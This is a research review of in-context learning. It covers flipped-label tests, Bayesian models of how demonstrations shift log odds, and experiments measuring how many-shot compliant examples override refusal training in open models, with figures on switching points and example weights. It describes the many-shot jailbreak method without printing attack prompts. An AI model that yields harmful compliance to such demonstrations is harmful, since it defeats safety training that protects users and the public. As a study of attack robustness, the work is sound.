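When the prompt included instructions, replacing ordinary labels with arbitrary ones lowered the model's score by 11.5 points before symbol tuning and 4.4 points after it. With arbitrary labels, however, removing the instructions lowered the score by 12.6 points before symbol tuning and 16.4 points after it. A model can therefore learn to depend less on the meanings of output labels and still depend heavily on a description of the task. The instructions presumably help it identify which feature of the inputs the arbitrary labels correspond to.

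In the flipped-label test, the researchers also reversed the answers they counted as correct, so high accuracy means the model followed the demonstrations. This is the reverse of Wei and Zhou's scoring. Flan-PaLM scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion and 34.0 in the 540-billion. The training data contained no flipped labels, so the models had learned a general tendency to follow how inputs are paired with labels, which carried over to this new case.

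The researchers describe this as restoring an ability that instruction tuning had removed, because the symbol-tuned models matched or outperformed the original PaLM models. But the recovery was partial, since average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing, although the models clearly followed the flipped rule on some datasets. The smallest model also lost 6.3 points on ordinary prompts with instructions and meaningful labels, possibly because it had overfitted to the symbols.

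Symbol tuning took only 1,000 to 4,000 training steps. A short period of training after pretraining can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's resistance to a demonstrated mapping, so that resistance does not depend only on the model's size and pretraining. If refusals behave like label meanings in this respect, training a model to learn better from examples might also make its refusals easier to override. The symbol-tuning experiments did not test this.

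### A measure that is always zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, a November 2025 study by Anantha Padmanaban Krishna Kumar, appears to show that flipping is impossible in small models. It tests eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using one to eight demonstrations per prompt. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task.

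The formal definition of this rate is

P(prediction = true label and prediction = flipped label)

For a favourable review, the true label is "POS" and the flipped label is "NEG", so a single prediction cannot match both. In tasks with three or four classes, Krishna Kumar rotated the labels so that each class received the name of the next one, and the true label again always differed from the demonstrated one. The rate is therefore zero by definition, even for a model that follows the flipped rule perfectly.

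Elsewhere the paper describes the rate as the share of predictions that are correct under the flipped rule, which would be a reasonable measure. Krishna Kumar reports this share separately as "prompt alignment", and it is well above zero. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2, the standard set of film-review sentences, eight flipped demonstrations produced 47.4% accuracy against the true labels and 52.6% agreement with the flipped ones. Guessing would produce about the same result. The study did not include the test with unrelated labels, which could help show whether the model was guessing or following the rule on about half the items.

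Some of the other results contradict the claim that small models cannot flip their labels. Five of the tasks have two classes, which gives 40 combinations of model and task. With eight flipped demonstrations, accuracy was below 50% in 13 of them. Not all 13 are evidence of flipping. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, scored 34.8% on paraphrases, but it had also scored about 33% after a single demonstration whether the label was correct or flipped, so it was probably giving nearly the same answer every time. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gives stronger evidence of flipping. On SST-2 it scored 91.9% with correct labels and 37.4% with flipped ones, which in the mixture model corresponds to following the flipped rule on about 65% of items.

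The tasks with more than two classes better support the study's conclusion. On news topics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the true label 43.9% of the time and the rotated label 20.8% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. The demonstrations made the model give the usual answers less often but did not get it to follow the new rule. But eight demonstrations provide only about two examples per topic, which is little evidence for a rule that changes all four labels.

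The study also provides a newer comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B against the true labels on the two-class tasks, with eight demonstrations.

| Task | Base, correct labels | Base, flipped labels | Tuned, correct labels | Tuned, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
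| Longer film reviews | 92.2 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech | 75.2 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Duplicate questions | 77.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Paraphrases | 71.1 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 |

Flipped labels lowered the base model's accuracy more than the tuned model's in four of the five tasks. The exception was paraphrases, where the tuned model was weaker even with correct labels. The results agree with those from PaLM, although the models come from different companies. However, the tuned model went through all of Meta's later training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference optimisation.

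### More examples

Eight demonstrations may be too few. The base model's accuracy on SST-2 with flipped labels was 83.4% with two demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, so it was still falling steeply when the experiment stopped. Wei and Zhou used 32 demonstrations in their two-class tasks.

Kossen and colleagues measured performance at every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt. They tested LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and scored their answers against the flipped labels. Accuracy generally rose above chance, even in smaller models. They see this as evidence against Wei and Zhou's claim that small models do not change their predictions. Arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" took more examples to learn than ordinary labels but fewer than flipped ones.

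Even with the maximum number of examples, the models remained less certain about flipped labels than about ordinary ones. Kossen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. On SST-2, entropy was higher with flipped labels by 0.52 in Llama-2-7B and by 0.17 in Llama-2-70B. If these figures use natural logarithms and a model is 98% certain with ordinary labels, the increases would lower its certainty to about 69% and 92.5%. So the largest model almost overcame its prior on this task. On a four-way news topic test, though, the gap grew with model size, from 0.75 to 1.00.

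Kossen and colleagues concluded that pretraining has a lasting effect that examples cannot remove, because the gap had stopped shrinking. The gap might stay the same with hundreds more examples, but the experiment could not test this because the models could not accept long enough prompts. The study included no models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for turning base models into assistants. It did include two instruction-tuned Falcon models, with mixed results. The tuned 40-billion-parameter model had a larger entropy gap than the ordinary version on SST-2 (0.48 against 0.39) but a smaller one on subjective and objective sentences (0.16 against 0.23).

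In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested much longer prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, including some with flipped labels for financial sentiment. Liu cites the findings as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites them as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples. Both could be right if the number of examples needed depends on model size.

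*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that, in a repeat of the financial-sentiment test, the model could learn the flipped labels but needed substantially more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. A series of compliant answers could override refusals partly by showing the model what kind of assistant is speaking, which would be closer to adopting a persona than to learning an arbitrary change of labels. If so, flipped-label experiments might overestimate how many examples it takes to override a refusal.

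The position of the examples matters as well as their number. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations in different orders, and the models favoured whichever rule they saw last. In a more extreme case, Liu found that one correct demonstration just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, despite seven earlier demonstrations with the misleading label. The same demonstration had no effect at the start of the prompt. Experiments that add examples therefore need to control what comes immediately before the test item.

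### Written reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration includes written reasoning steps before its answer, and the model writes similar steps before answering the new question. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this format in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* to test whether wrong examples can override what a model learned in pretraining. In one version of the demonstrations, they kept the reasoning correct but changed the final answer, and in another they corrupted the reasoning but kept the answer correct. The tasks were tracking whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, working out dates, and solving school mathematics problems.

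With four or five demonstrations, neither wrong answers nor corrupted reasoning made much difference. With up to 40, wrong answers lowered accuracy most sharply on the coin task, where the researchers had always swapped "yes" and "no". They report that an 8-billion-parameter model learned the reversed labels. Corrupted reasoning had little effect on this task as long as the final answers were correct, which suggests that the model relied more on how questions matched answers than on the reasoning steps.

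Accuracy on the date and mathematics tasks fell more gradually, to nearly half its original level with 40 wrong-answer demonstrations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the larger range of possible answers. But the wrong answers in these tasks were also random, so only the coin task tested whether models would flip correct answers.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a fairly small model can learn flipped labels while writing out its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning caused the flipping. They increased the number of examples but didn't test the same flipped demonstrations without the reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that small transformers and other models learned flipped labels on some tasks without chain-of-thought demonstrations. Yang and colleagues also used base models with reasoning demonstrated in the prompt, so their results may not apply to assistants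 trained to reason at length before they answer.

### Describing the new rule, and fine-tuning on it

A prompt can also state that the labels are flipped, which tests the effect of a description without changing the demonstrated mapping. Kossen and colleagues found that such instructions improved predictions when there were few demonstrations, but eventually stopped helping as more were added. The instructions and the demonstrations seem to have supplied much of the same information. Neither eliminated the effect of pretraining.

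*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares demonstrations with fine-tuning on a flipped task. The model had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, answering "No" if it does and "Yes" if it doesn't. Gemma-2 27B, an open model from Google, performed very poorly when it had only examples in the prompt. It did much better after fine-tuning on examples of the flipped task, especially when the fine-tuning prompts contained several demonstrations. Telling the model during both training and testing that all answers were flipped considerably improved the results of both kinds of fine-tuning.

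So the same examples can have a much larger effect when the model is trained on them than when they appear in the prompt. The model could represent the flipped rule but did not adopt it from demonstrations in the prompt alone. However, this result comes from a single task, which requires the model to solve a small logical problem before it can apply the flipped label.

### Larger and newer models

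No one appears to have published a flipped-label test of the leading AI models of 2026. The most recent flipped-label test, by Gao and Gao in November 2026, used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Within one model family, they found that the margin with flipped labels rose with size over this range. Extending the trend to current assistants would be speculative, because they differ in later training as well as in size.

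The closest evidence from larger recent models concerns images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, on edited images such as a peacock with three legs. Without examples, models often answer that it has two legs, as peacocks normally do. The researchers added up to 32 examples of the same kind of question with answers that matched the pictures. They balanced the answers so that a model could not improve just by repeating a common one.

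With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on the edited images rose by 27.2 points in the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points in the 32-billion version. On ordinary images, where the usual answer is correct, accuracy rose by only 2.9 points in the larger model and fell by 1.6 points in the smaller one. Learning the answer format should have helped with both kinds of image, so the examples did more than teach the format. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less specific to the edited images.

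Unlike flipped labels, the demonstrated answers here were true, so the model didn't have to learn a new meaning for "two" or "three". It only had to rely on the picture instead of its prior knowledge of peacocks. Examples can therefore change which of its existing abilities a large model uses. Overriding a refusal may be similar, since a model that declines a request may still be able to answer it. The improvement came with a loss on counting legs, the hardest task, where accuracy on ordinary images fell by 6 to 7 points in the two largest models.

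## Mathematical models of examples as evidence

The number of examples it takes to change a language model's behaviour differs between models and tasks. Researchers try to explain this with Bayesian models, which treat each example as evidence. These models also distinguish between two possible effects of a task label, which could make a behaviour more likely before any examples appear or make each example count for more.

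### Prior odds and evidence

Suppose that an assistant's next reply follows one of two patterns, c, in which it complies with harmful requests, and c′, in which it refuses them. Before any examples, c has a low probability, p(c), called the prior. If x stands for the examples in the prompt, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the odds of compliance after the examples. On the right, the first factor is the odds before the examples, and the second is how much better the examples fit compliance than refusal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

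log odds after the examples = log prior odds + evidence from the examples

If each example is three times as likely under c as under c′, it triples the odds of c over c′, adding log 3 (about 1.1) to the log odds. Gao and Gao's sum R + P has the same form, with P as the prior and R as the evidence.

With independent examples, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Real models learn more slowly. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, first reported that the effect of compliant examples on safety-trained models follows a power law in the number of examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, builds this into the Bayesian sum. They assume that a model's prediction error on the nth example exceeds its eventual minimum by A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding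 up this excess over N examples gives roughly A × N^(1−α)/(1−α), and they let the evidence grow at the same rate:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, γ is the weight of the examples, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. (The signs follow the paper's final model; an intermediate equation has them reversed.) When α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so four examples provide twice as much evidence as one, and the hundredth adds about a twentieth as much as the first.

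The probability of compliance is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. It reaches 50% when the log odds are zero, at the switching point

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The exponent α does not follow from Bayes' rule alone. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which uses the same switching-point formula to study how models learn graphs from context, attributes the diminishing returns to correlation between observations. This explanation is plausible for demonstrations, which often resemble each other. But researchers estimate α from the behaviour they want to explain, so the formula is partly a theory and partly a summary of observed curves.

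### Two ways a task label could act

With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model complies with 0.25% of harmful requests when given no examples, and compliance reaches 50% at N* = 6² = 36 examples. If a task label that invites compliance raises the prior to b = −4, compliance with no examples rises to 1.8% and N* falls to 16. If the label instead doubles the weight of the examples, so that γ = 2, compliance with no examples stays at 0.25% but N* falls to 9.

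| Number of examples | No label | Label raises the prior | Label doubles the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 9 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 50% | 88.1% | 99.8% |

An experiment that always uses four examples cannot distinguish a label that raises the prior from one that changes the weight of the examples. Testing the labels without examples would separate them in principle, but out of 100 harmful requests, the model would comply with about two under the first kind of label and probably none under the second. It is more practical to vary the number of examples and compare the log odds of compliance. The first kind of label adds the same amount to the log odds however many examples there are, while the effect of the second grows with the number of examples.

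In the column where the label raises the prior, the label adds 2 to the log odds of compliance and 16 examples add 4, whether or not the other is present. Percentages can make the two seem to reinforce each other. The label alone produces 1.8% compliance, the examples alone produce 11.9%, and both together produce 50%, while adding the separate increases would give only 13.5%. The four-condition experiment described earlier should therefore compare log odds as well as compliance rates. Goworek and Dubossarsky's result looks more like a change of weight, since their inserted sentence had almost no effect until an instruction had redefined one of the words.

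In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) show in theory that an instruction that never appeared with the intended task in pretraining shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, even if the prompt repeats it beside every example. The evidence from the examples keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs that shift. If every example carries a different misleading instruction, each one adds a new shift, and the total may grow as fast as the evidence. The proof is for an idealised predictor and applies to a real model only as far as the model behaves like that predictor.

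To illustrate this, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, between 1 and 50 worked additions. They replaced the plus sign with either a multiplication sign in every example or a random wrong sign in each, but kept the sums as the answers. They measured how much each added example changed the log-probability of the correct digits. When the wrong sign stayed the same, the changes were large at first and then faded. When it varied, the changes stayed irregular, with large spikes even after many examples. This is close to a test of a misleading task label against a demonstrated mapping, and the model inferred the mapping more clearly when the wrong label stayed the same. However, the test used a single question and measured the stability of the answer, not accuracy over many questions.

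An example's weight also depends on which rules it can distinguish. Tong and colleagues point out that pairing Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris fits both "capital" and "largest city", while pairing Australia with Sydney rules out "capital". On a task that matched countries with sports, the same Qwen model reached 60% accuracy with eight examples that pointed to one rule and 20% with eight ambiguous ones. A helpful answer to a harmless request should be weak evidence that an assistant will comply with harmful requests, because an assistant that refuses them would give the same answer. A logistic regression on mixed demonstrations can estimate a separate weight for each kind of example, since it also works in log odds.

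A model's compliance rate without examples does not show how easily examples would change its behaviour either. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) represents the prior as imaginary earlier observations of two labels. In both of its calculations, the new label starts with a probability of 3.2%. If the prior equals 0.31 observations, one example raises this to 77% and three raise it to 91%. If the prior equals 3.1 observations, one example raises it to 27% and three to only 51%.

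Dalal and Misra suggest that larger models flip labels sooner because they spread their probability over more labels, which leaves a weaker prior for any two of them. They chose the numbers in their calculation to show that this could happen and did not measure them in models of different sizes. But the calculation shows that two assistants with the same refusal rate in ordinary use could respond very differently to examples.

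### Tests on personas and flipped labels

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on five personas that assistants normally reject: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the assistant would say a given statement. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model could not do well by repeating one answer. This avoids the problem that Liu found with demonstrations that all have the same label.

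The researchers put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt and measured the probability of the answer that matched the persona. They also strengthened or weakened the persona with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, just as a change in the prior would. They tested each persona with 25 different numbers of examples at each of 29 steering strengths, averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples, and fitted the formula to the averages.

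For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between the predictions and the held-out results averaged 0.98 over the five personas, and the correlation for the switching points was 0.97. Two other models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, gave similar results, although the smaller one's switching-point correlation was 0.91. The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, but that model began to match the personas after only a few examples.

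These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. The researchers held out steering strengths, not numbers of examples, so they fitted the formula to results from the full range of 0 to 128 examples. The test supports the claim that changing the prior moves the whole curve, but it does not show that anyone could predict a model's behaviour with 100 examples from its behaviour with ten. A correlation can also be high when the predictions are consistently too high or too low. Averaging over 100 sets of examples may also hide large differences between individual prompts.

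Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to the flipped financial-sentiment test, in which they rotated the meanings of the three labels, and got a held-out correlation of 0.96. A lower prior, a smaller weight or a larger α could each explain why the model needed many more examples there than for a persona. *Belief or Circuitry?* proposes that more complex rules start with lower priors. That could explain the difference if an unfamiliar labelling scheme is more complex to a model than a familiar type of character.

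The authors acknowledge that they consider only two-way choices. Even the test with three labels is a choice between the ordinary labelling and the rotated one. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a case that a two-way choice cannot represent, in which the examples used a made-up operation that added two numbers and then added one. With no examples, the model replied that it did not know the rule. As examples accumulated, it first treated the operation as ordinary addition and only later learned to add the extra one. The early examples therefore made a familiar but wrong rule more likely. Something similar could happen with refusals if a few compliant examples suggest, for instance, that the prompt is fiction.

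The persona tests also differ from tests of refusal because they measure one-word self-descriptions, such as a "Yes" to a psychopathic statement. To comply with a harmful request, a model has to write a substantive answer that its training discourages.

### When a behaviour returns after fine-tuning

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, examined what happens when fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour and examples then demonstrate it. In their formula, the behaviour has prior ρ⁺ and gives each example probability P⁺, while the alternatives have prior ρ⁻ and give it probability P⁻. After n examples, the log odds are

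log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn × log(P⁺/P⁻)

where K measures how efficiently the model uses each example. This is the earlier formula with α = 0, so evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples. The two formulas turn log odds into predictions differently. In this one, the probability of the next demonstrated output levels off at P⁺, the most that the model would give it even if it were certain of the behaviour.

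Fine-tuning could lower the prior, ρ⁺, or damage the model's knowledge of how to produce the behaviour, which would lower P⁺. The difference matters because examples can make up for a low prior. Suppose ρ⁺ is 1%, P⁺ is 0.8, P⁻ is 0.4 and K is 1. Each example doubles the odds, so the behaviour becomes more likely than the alternatives after seven examples. If fine-tuning cuts the prior to 0.1%, ten examples are enough. With the discounted formula and b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, cutting the prior odds to a tenth moves the switching point from 36 examples to about 69. This gives more protection than in the first example, but a long enough prompt can still overcome it. Lasting protection would require training that reduces the weight of the examples, such as fine-tuning that flattens the power law.

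Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sequences generated by five random processes in equal proportions. They suppressed four of the processes, either by supervised fine-tuning on the fifth alone or by preference optimisation that favoured it, and then put examples of the suppressed processes in the prompt. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the fitted priors a lot, but not the models' knowledge of each process. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped restoring the suppressed processes. Preference optimisation changed the models' knowledge more, and even lowered the probabilities for the process it was meant to favour.

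According to the paper's abstract, Bayesian laws accurately predict when suppressed behaviours will return. However, the errors reported for models with suppressed behaviours come from formulas fitted to the whole of each curve. The typical error was about 7% of the average probability after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5% after preference optimisation. The researchers tested real forecasts only on models that had not yet had any behaviour suppressed, fitting each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicting the rest. The Bayesian formula had an error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the best alternative, an ordinary power law. This is good evidence that the formula can forecast learning from examples in toy models, but weaker evidence that it can forecast the failure of safety training.

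Arora and colleagues also fitted the formulas to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The Bayesian formula had an average error of 16.3%, compared with 16.0% to 16.8% for the three alternatives. They then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on tests that included personas and harmful requests. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but the fitted probability of that behaviour still levelled off at a high value with enough examples.

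They conclude that instruction tuning changes the model's prior but not its knowledge of the task. That conclusion depends on the Bayesian formula being the right description, and the rival formulas, which contain no prior, fit about equally well, so the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. They also measured the probability of the demonstrated answers, which differs from a compliance rate because a model might comply using different wording.

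### Departures from Bayesian updating

Researchers can test some consequences of Bayesian reasoning without fitting a curve. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin. It could predict the next flip directly, or it could first generate many continuations and predict a later flip after each one. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the average of these predictions should equal the direct prediction. This is called the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner has it when the order of the observations does not matter.

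Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on models including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several versions of GPT. When the models were given 50 flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more common when they generated 100. In a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the reference, even in short continuations.

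Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They concede that small errors build up over long continuations, since a 1% chance of a mistake at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one over 100 steps. The violations over short continuations are therefore the stronger evidence. All the tests used small artificial datasets, and none measured how a model responds to a long series of examples that someone else has written.

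Example order is a more direct problem for predicting compliance. The formula b + γN^(1−α) depends only on the number of examples, so it gives the same prediction for every order and cannot reproduce the order effects that Kossen et al. and Liu found.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that sensitivity to order need not refute the Bayesian account. They treat it as a measurable loss in predictive accuracy and trace it to how transformers encode each token's position. On this view, the formula could describe the average over many orders and still be wrong about any particular prompt. The average would therefore be little help in predicting whether a specific conversation will override a refusal.

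One possible correction is to give older examples less weight. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 flips of a coin whose probability of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Bayesian updating that gradually discounted older flips matched the models' predictions better than updating that weighted all flips equally.

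Gupta and colleagues also compared describing the coin's bias with showing example flips. When the prompt only stated how often the coin landed on heads, the statement had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. Adding as few as three example flips improved the predictions significantly, although even 100 did not make them fully accurate. The examples affected the predictions more than the description did, as the mapping account would predict, but the models had not been trained to refuse either answer.

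More recent tests suggest that the size of each update depends on the model and on how the evidence arrives. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters one coin flip per conversation turn. After 15 heads in 20 flips, a Bayesian learner with no initial preference would put the chance of heads at 16/22, or 73%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Small models could also give visibly different predictions when given the same flips in a single prompt. A value of γ estimated from one model or prompt format may therefore give the wrong switching point for another.

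## Experiments that vary the examples given to models trained to refuse

The Bayesian formula suggests that helpful answers to harmless requests should hardly affect whether a model complies with a harmful one. Dai and Patel tested this with prompts that mixed helpful answers to harmless and harmful requests and ended with a new harmful request. Unlike the classification studies, their experiment measures trained refusals directly.

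### Three hypotheses about which examples count

Each example is a request followed by a helpful answer. The request is harmful in a harmful example and ordinary in a harmless one. Dai and Patel compare three hypotheses about how the numbers of harmful examples, H, and harmless examples, B, affect compliance with the next harmful request.

Under the total-count hypothesis, only the total number of examples, H + B, matters, because the model learns that the assistant complies whatever the request. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the number of harmful examples, H, matters, because the model already answers harmless requests and learns nothing from more examples of this. Under the joint-count hypothesis, H and the number of harmless examples, B, both matter but have different effects. Harmless examples might raise compliance by making the model more cooperative in general, which the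 researchers call amplification. They might also lower it by strengthening the model's usual role as a helpful and harmless assistant, which the researchers call dilution.

| Hypothesis | Swap harmless examples for harmful ones, same total | Add harmless examples, same number of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Total-count | No change | Same effect as adding harmful ones |
| Harmful-count | Compliance rises | No change |
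| Joint-count | Compliance changes | Compliance rises or falls |

The joint-count hypothesis can fit almost any result, so the researchers tested the total-count hypothesis first. They tested the harmful-count hypothesis only after rejecting the total-count hypothesis.

### Models, requests and the refusal classifier

Dai and Patel tested four models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B; Olmo-3.1-32B, a larger relative of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3; OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; and Google's Gemma-4-31B. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google put its Gemma 4 models through the same safety evaluations as its Gemini models. All four tested models are much weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026.

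The harmful examples used 1,492 requests from an existing collection. The harmless requests came from three sources: general conversations, harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure. The main results use the general conversations. A version of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses wrote all the demonstrated answers. The researchers presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation and limited each to 2,000 characters so that neither the harmful nor the harmless examples would be much longer than the other.

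They then tested each model on 1,404 other harmful requests from three public test sets. They ran each request twice with different randomly chosen examples, which gave 2,808 answers for every combination of H and B.

The researchers used WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to classify requests and responses, to identify refusals. They counted an answer as compliance if WildGuard assigned "no" a higher probability than "yes" on the question of whether the answer was a refusal. A vague or irrelevant reply can therefore count as compliance.

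WildGuard detects refusals fairly accurately. In the tests reported in *WildGuard* (2024), it scored 94.0 out of 100 at detecting refusals of harmful requests, on a measure that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. Searching for typical refusal phrases scored 67.8. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares WildGuard with three human annotators on a harder set, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. WildGuard matched the annotators on 96.3% of the responses they agreed about, and matched their majority view on 89.5% of all responses. Some of the responses the annotators disagreed about complied only in part, so errors are most likely where it is unclear whether a response counts as a refusal.

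With no examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS complied with 10.3% of the test requests, Olmo with 15.7%, Gemma with 22.4% and Llama with 33.8%. Llama refused far more often in the test by Du and colleagues, but they used different prompts and counted refusals differently. One of the test sets here also includes requests that people had disguised to get past refusals. Changes within this experiment are therefore more informative than the rates.

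### Harmful and harmless examples have different effects

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel kept the number of examples fixed and made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them harmful. They repeated this with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples. If only the total number of examples mattered, the compliance rate would be the same at all five percentages.

They compared the five rates with a chi-squared test, which gives the probability of differences at least this large if the true rates were equal. Because they ran six tests for each model, they counted a result as significant only if this probability was below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083.

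Llama, Olmo and Gemma passed this threshold at every number of examples, and their compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples. GPT-OSS passed it with 8, 32, 64 and 128 examples, although its compliance stayed low throughout. The researchers conclude that all four models treat harmful and harmless examples differently.

The conclusion is much weaker for GPT-OSS than for the other models. When the harmless examples were rewrites of the harmful requests, GPT-OSS showed no significant difference at any number of examples. If neither kind of example has much effect, the compliance rate will be nearly flat under all three hypotheses and the test cannot distinguish them, so this result does not show that GPT-OSS treated the two kinds as equal evidence for compliance.

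The rewrites provide the study's best evidence on the other three models. The harmful and harmless requests had similar sentence structures, and the researchers shortened the harmless examples further to match the harmful ones in length. All three models still complied more as the share of harmful examples rose. The number and style of the examples don't explain this well, so the remaining explanation is the harmfulness of the demonstrated requests and answers.

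By contrast, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that harmless examples in very long prompts raised compliance about as much as harmful ones in some models, including Llama. They attribute the effect mainly to prompt length. Length cannot easily explain Dai and Patel's result, because they kept the number of examples constant while changing the content. Unlike Dai and Patel, Kim and colleagues put an instruction before the examples, and its wording may have contributed to the effect. They also used a much smaller test set of 50 harmful requests.

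### The weight of harmless examples

The second test kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. Dai and Patel fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 answers from each model:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

Here β₀ sets the starting level, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights of harmful and harmless examples. Adding 1 to each count lets the formula include prompts with no examples of one kind, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. If β₂ is zero, harmless examples have no effect, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. A positive β₂ indicates amplification, and a negative β₂ indicates dilution.

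The last column of the table shows what 31 harmless examples do to the odds of compliance, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

For Gemma, 31 harmless examples raise log(B + 1) from 0 to log 32, or about 3.47. Multiplying by −0.201 gives −0.70, and e^(−0.70) is about 0.50, so the odds of complying roughly halve. A hypothetical compliance rate of 60%, or odds of 1.5, would fall to 43%, or odds of 0.75. Later examples have less effect, and another 32 harmless ones would reduce the odds by only a further 13%.

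Harmless examples clearly reduced compliance in Gemma and Llama, even though they came from general conversations that mostly had nothing to do with safety. Olmo's result is close to what the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. Its coefficient was not significant, but the experiment was large enough to make a large effect in either direction unlikely. The reported p-value of 0.11 implies a standard error of about 0.007, so the data are compatible with 31 harmless examples changing Olmo's odds of complying by between a 9% fall and a 1% rise.

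The amplification in GPT-OSS is too small to matter much in practice. Its compliance rate with no examples is 10.3%, and a 12% increase in the odds would raise that to about 11.4%. The evidence is also weaker, with a p-value of 0.011. This p-value is approximate because the regression treats all the answers as independent, although each of the 1,404 requests appears about 30 times.

The formula also ignores the order of the examples, as the Bayesian formula does, but later examples had more effect than earlier ones in every model except GPT-OSS. This order effect does not explain the dilution, because the main experiments put the harmless examples first, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the test request. But adding them did make the conversation longer, which could account for some of the dilution.

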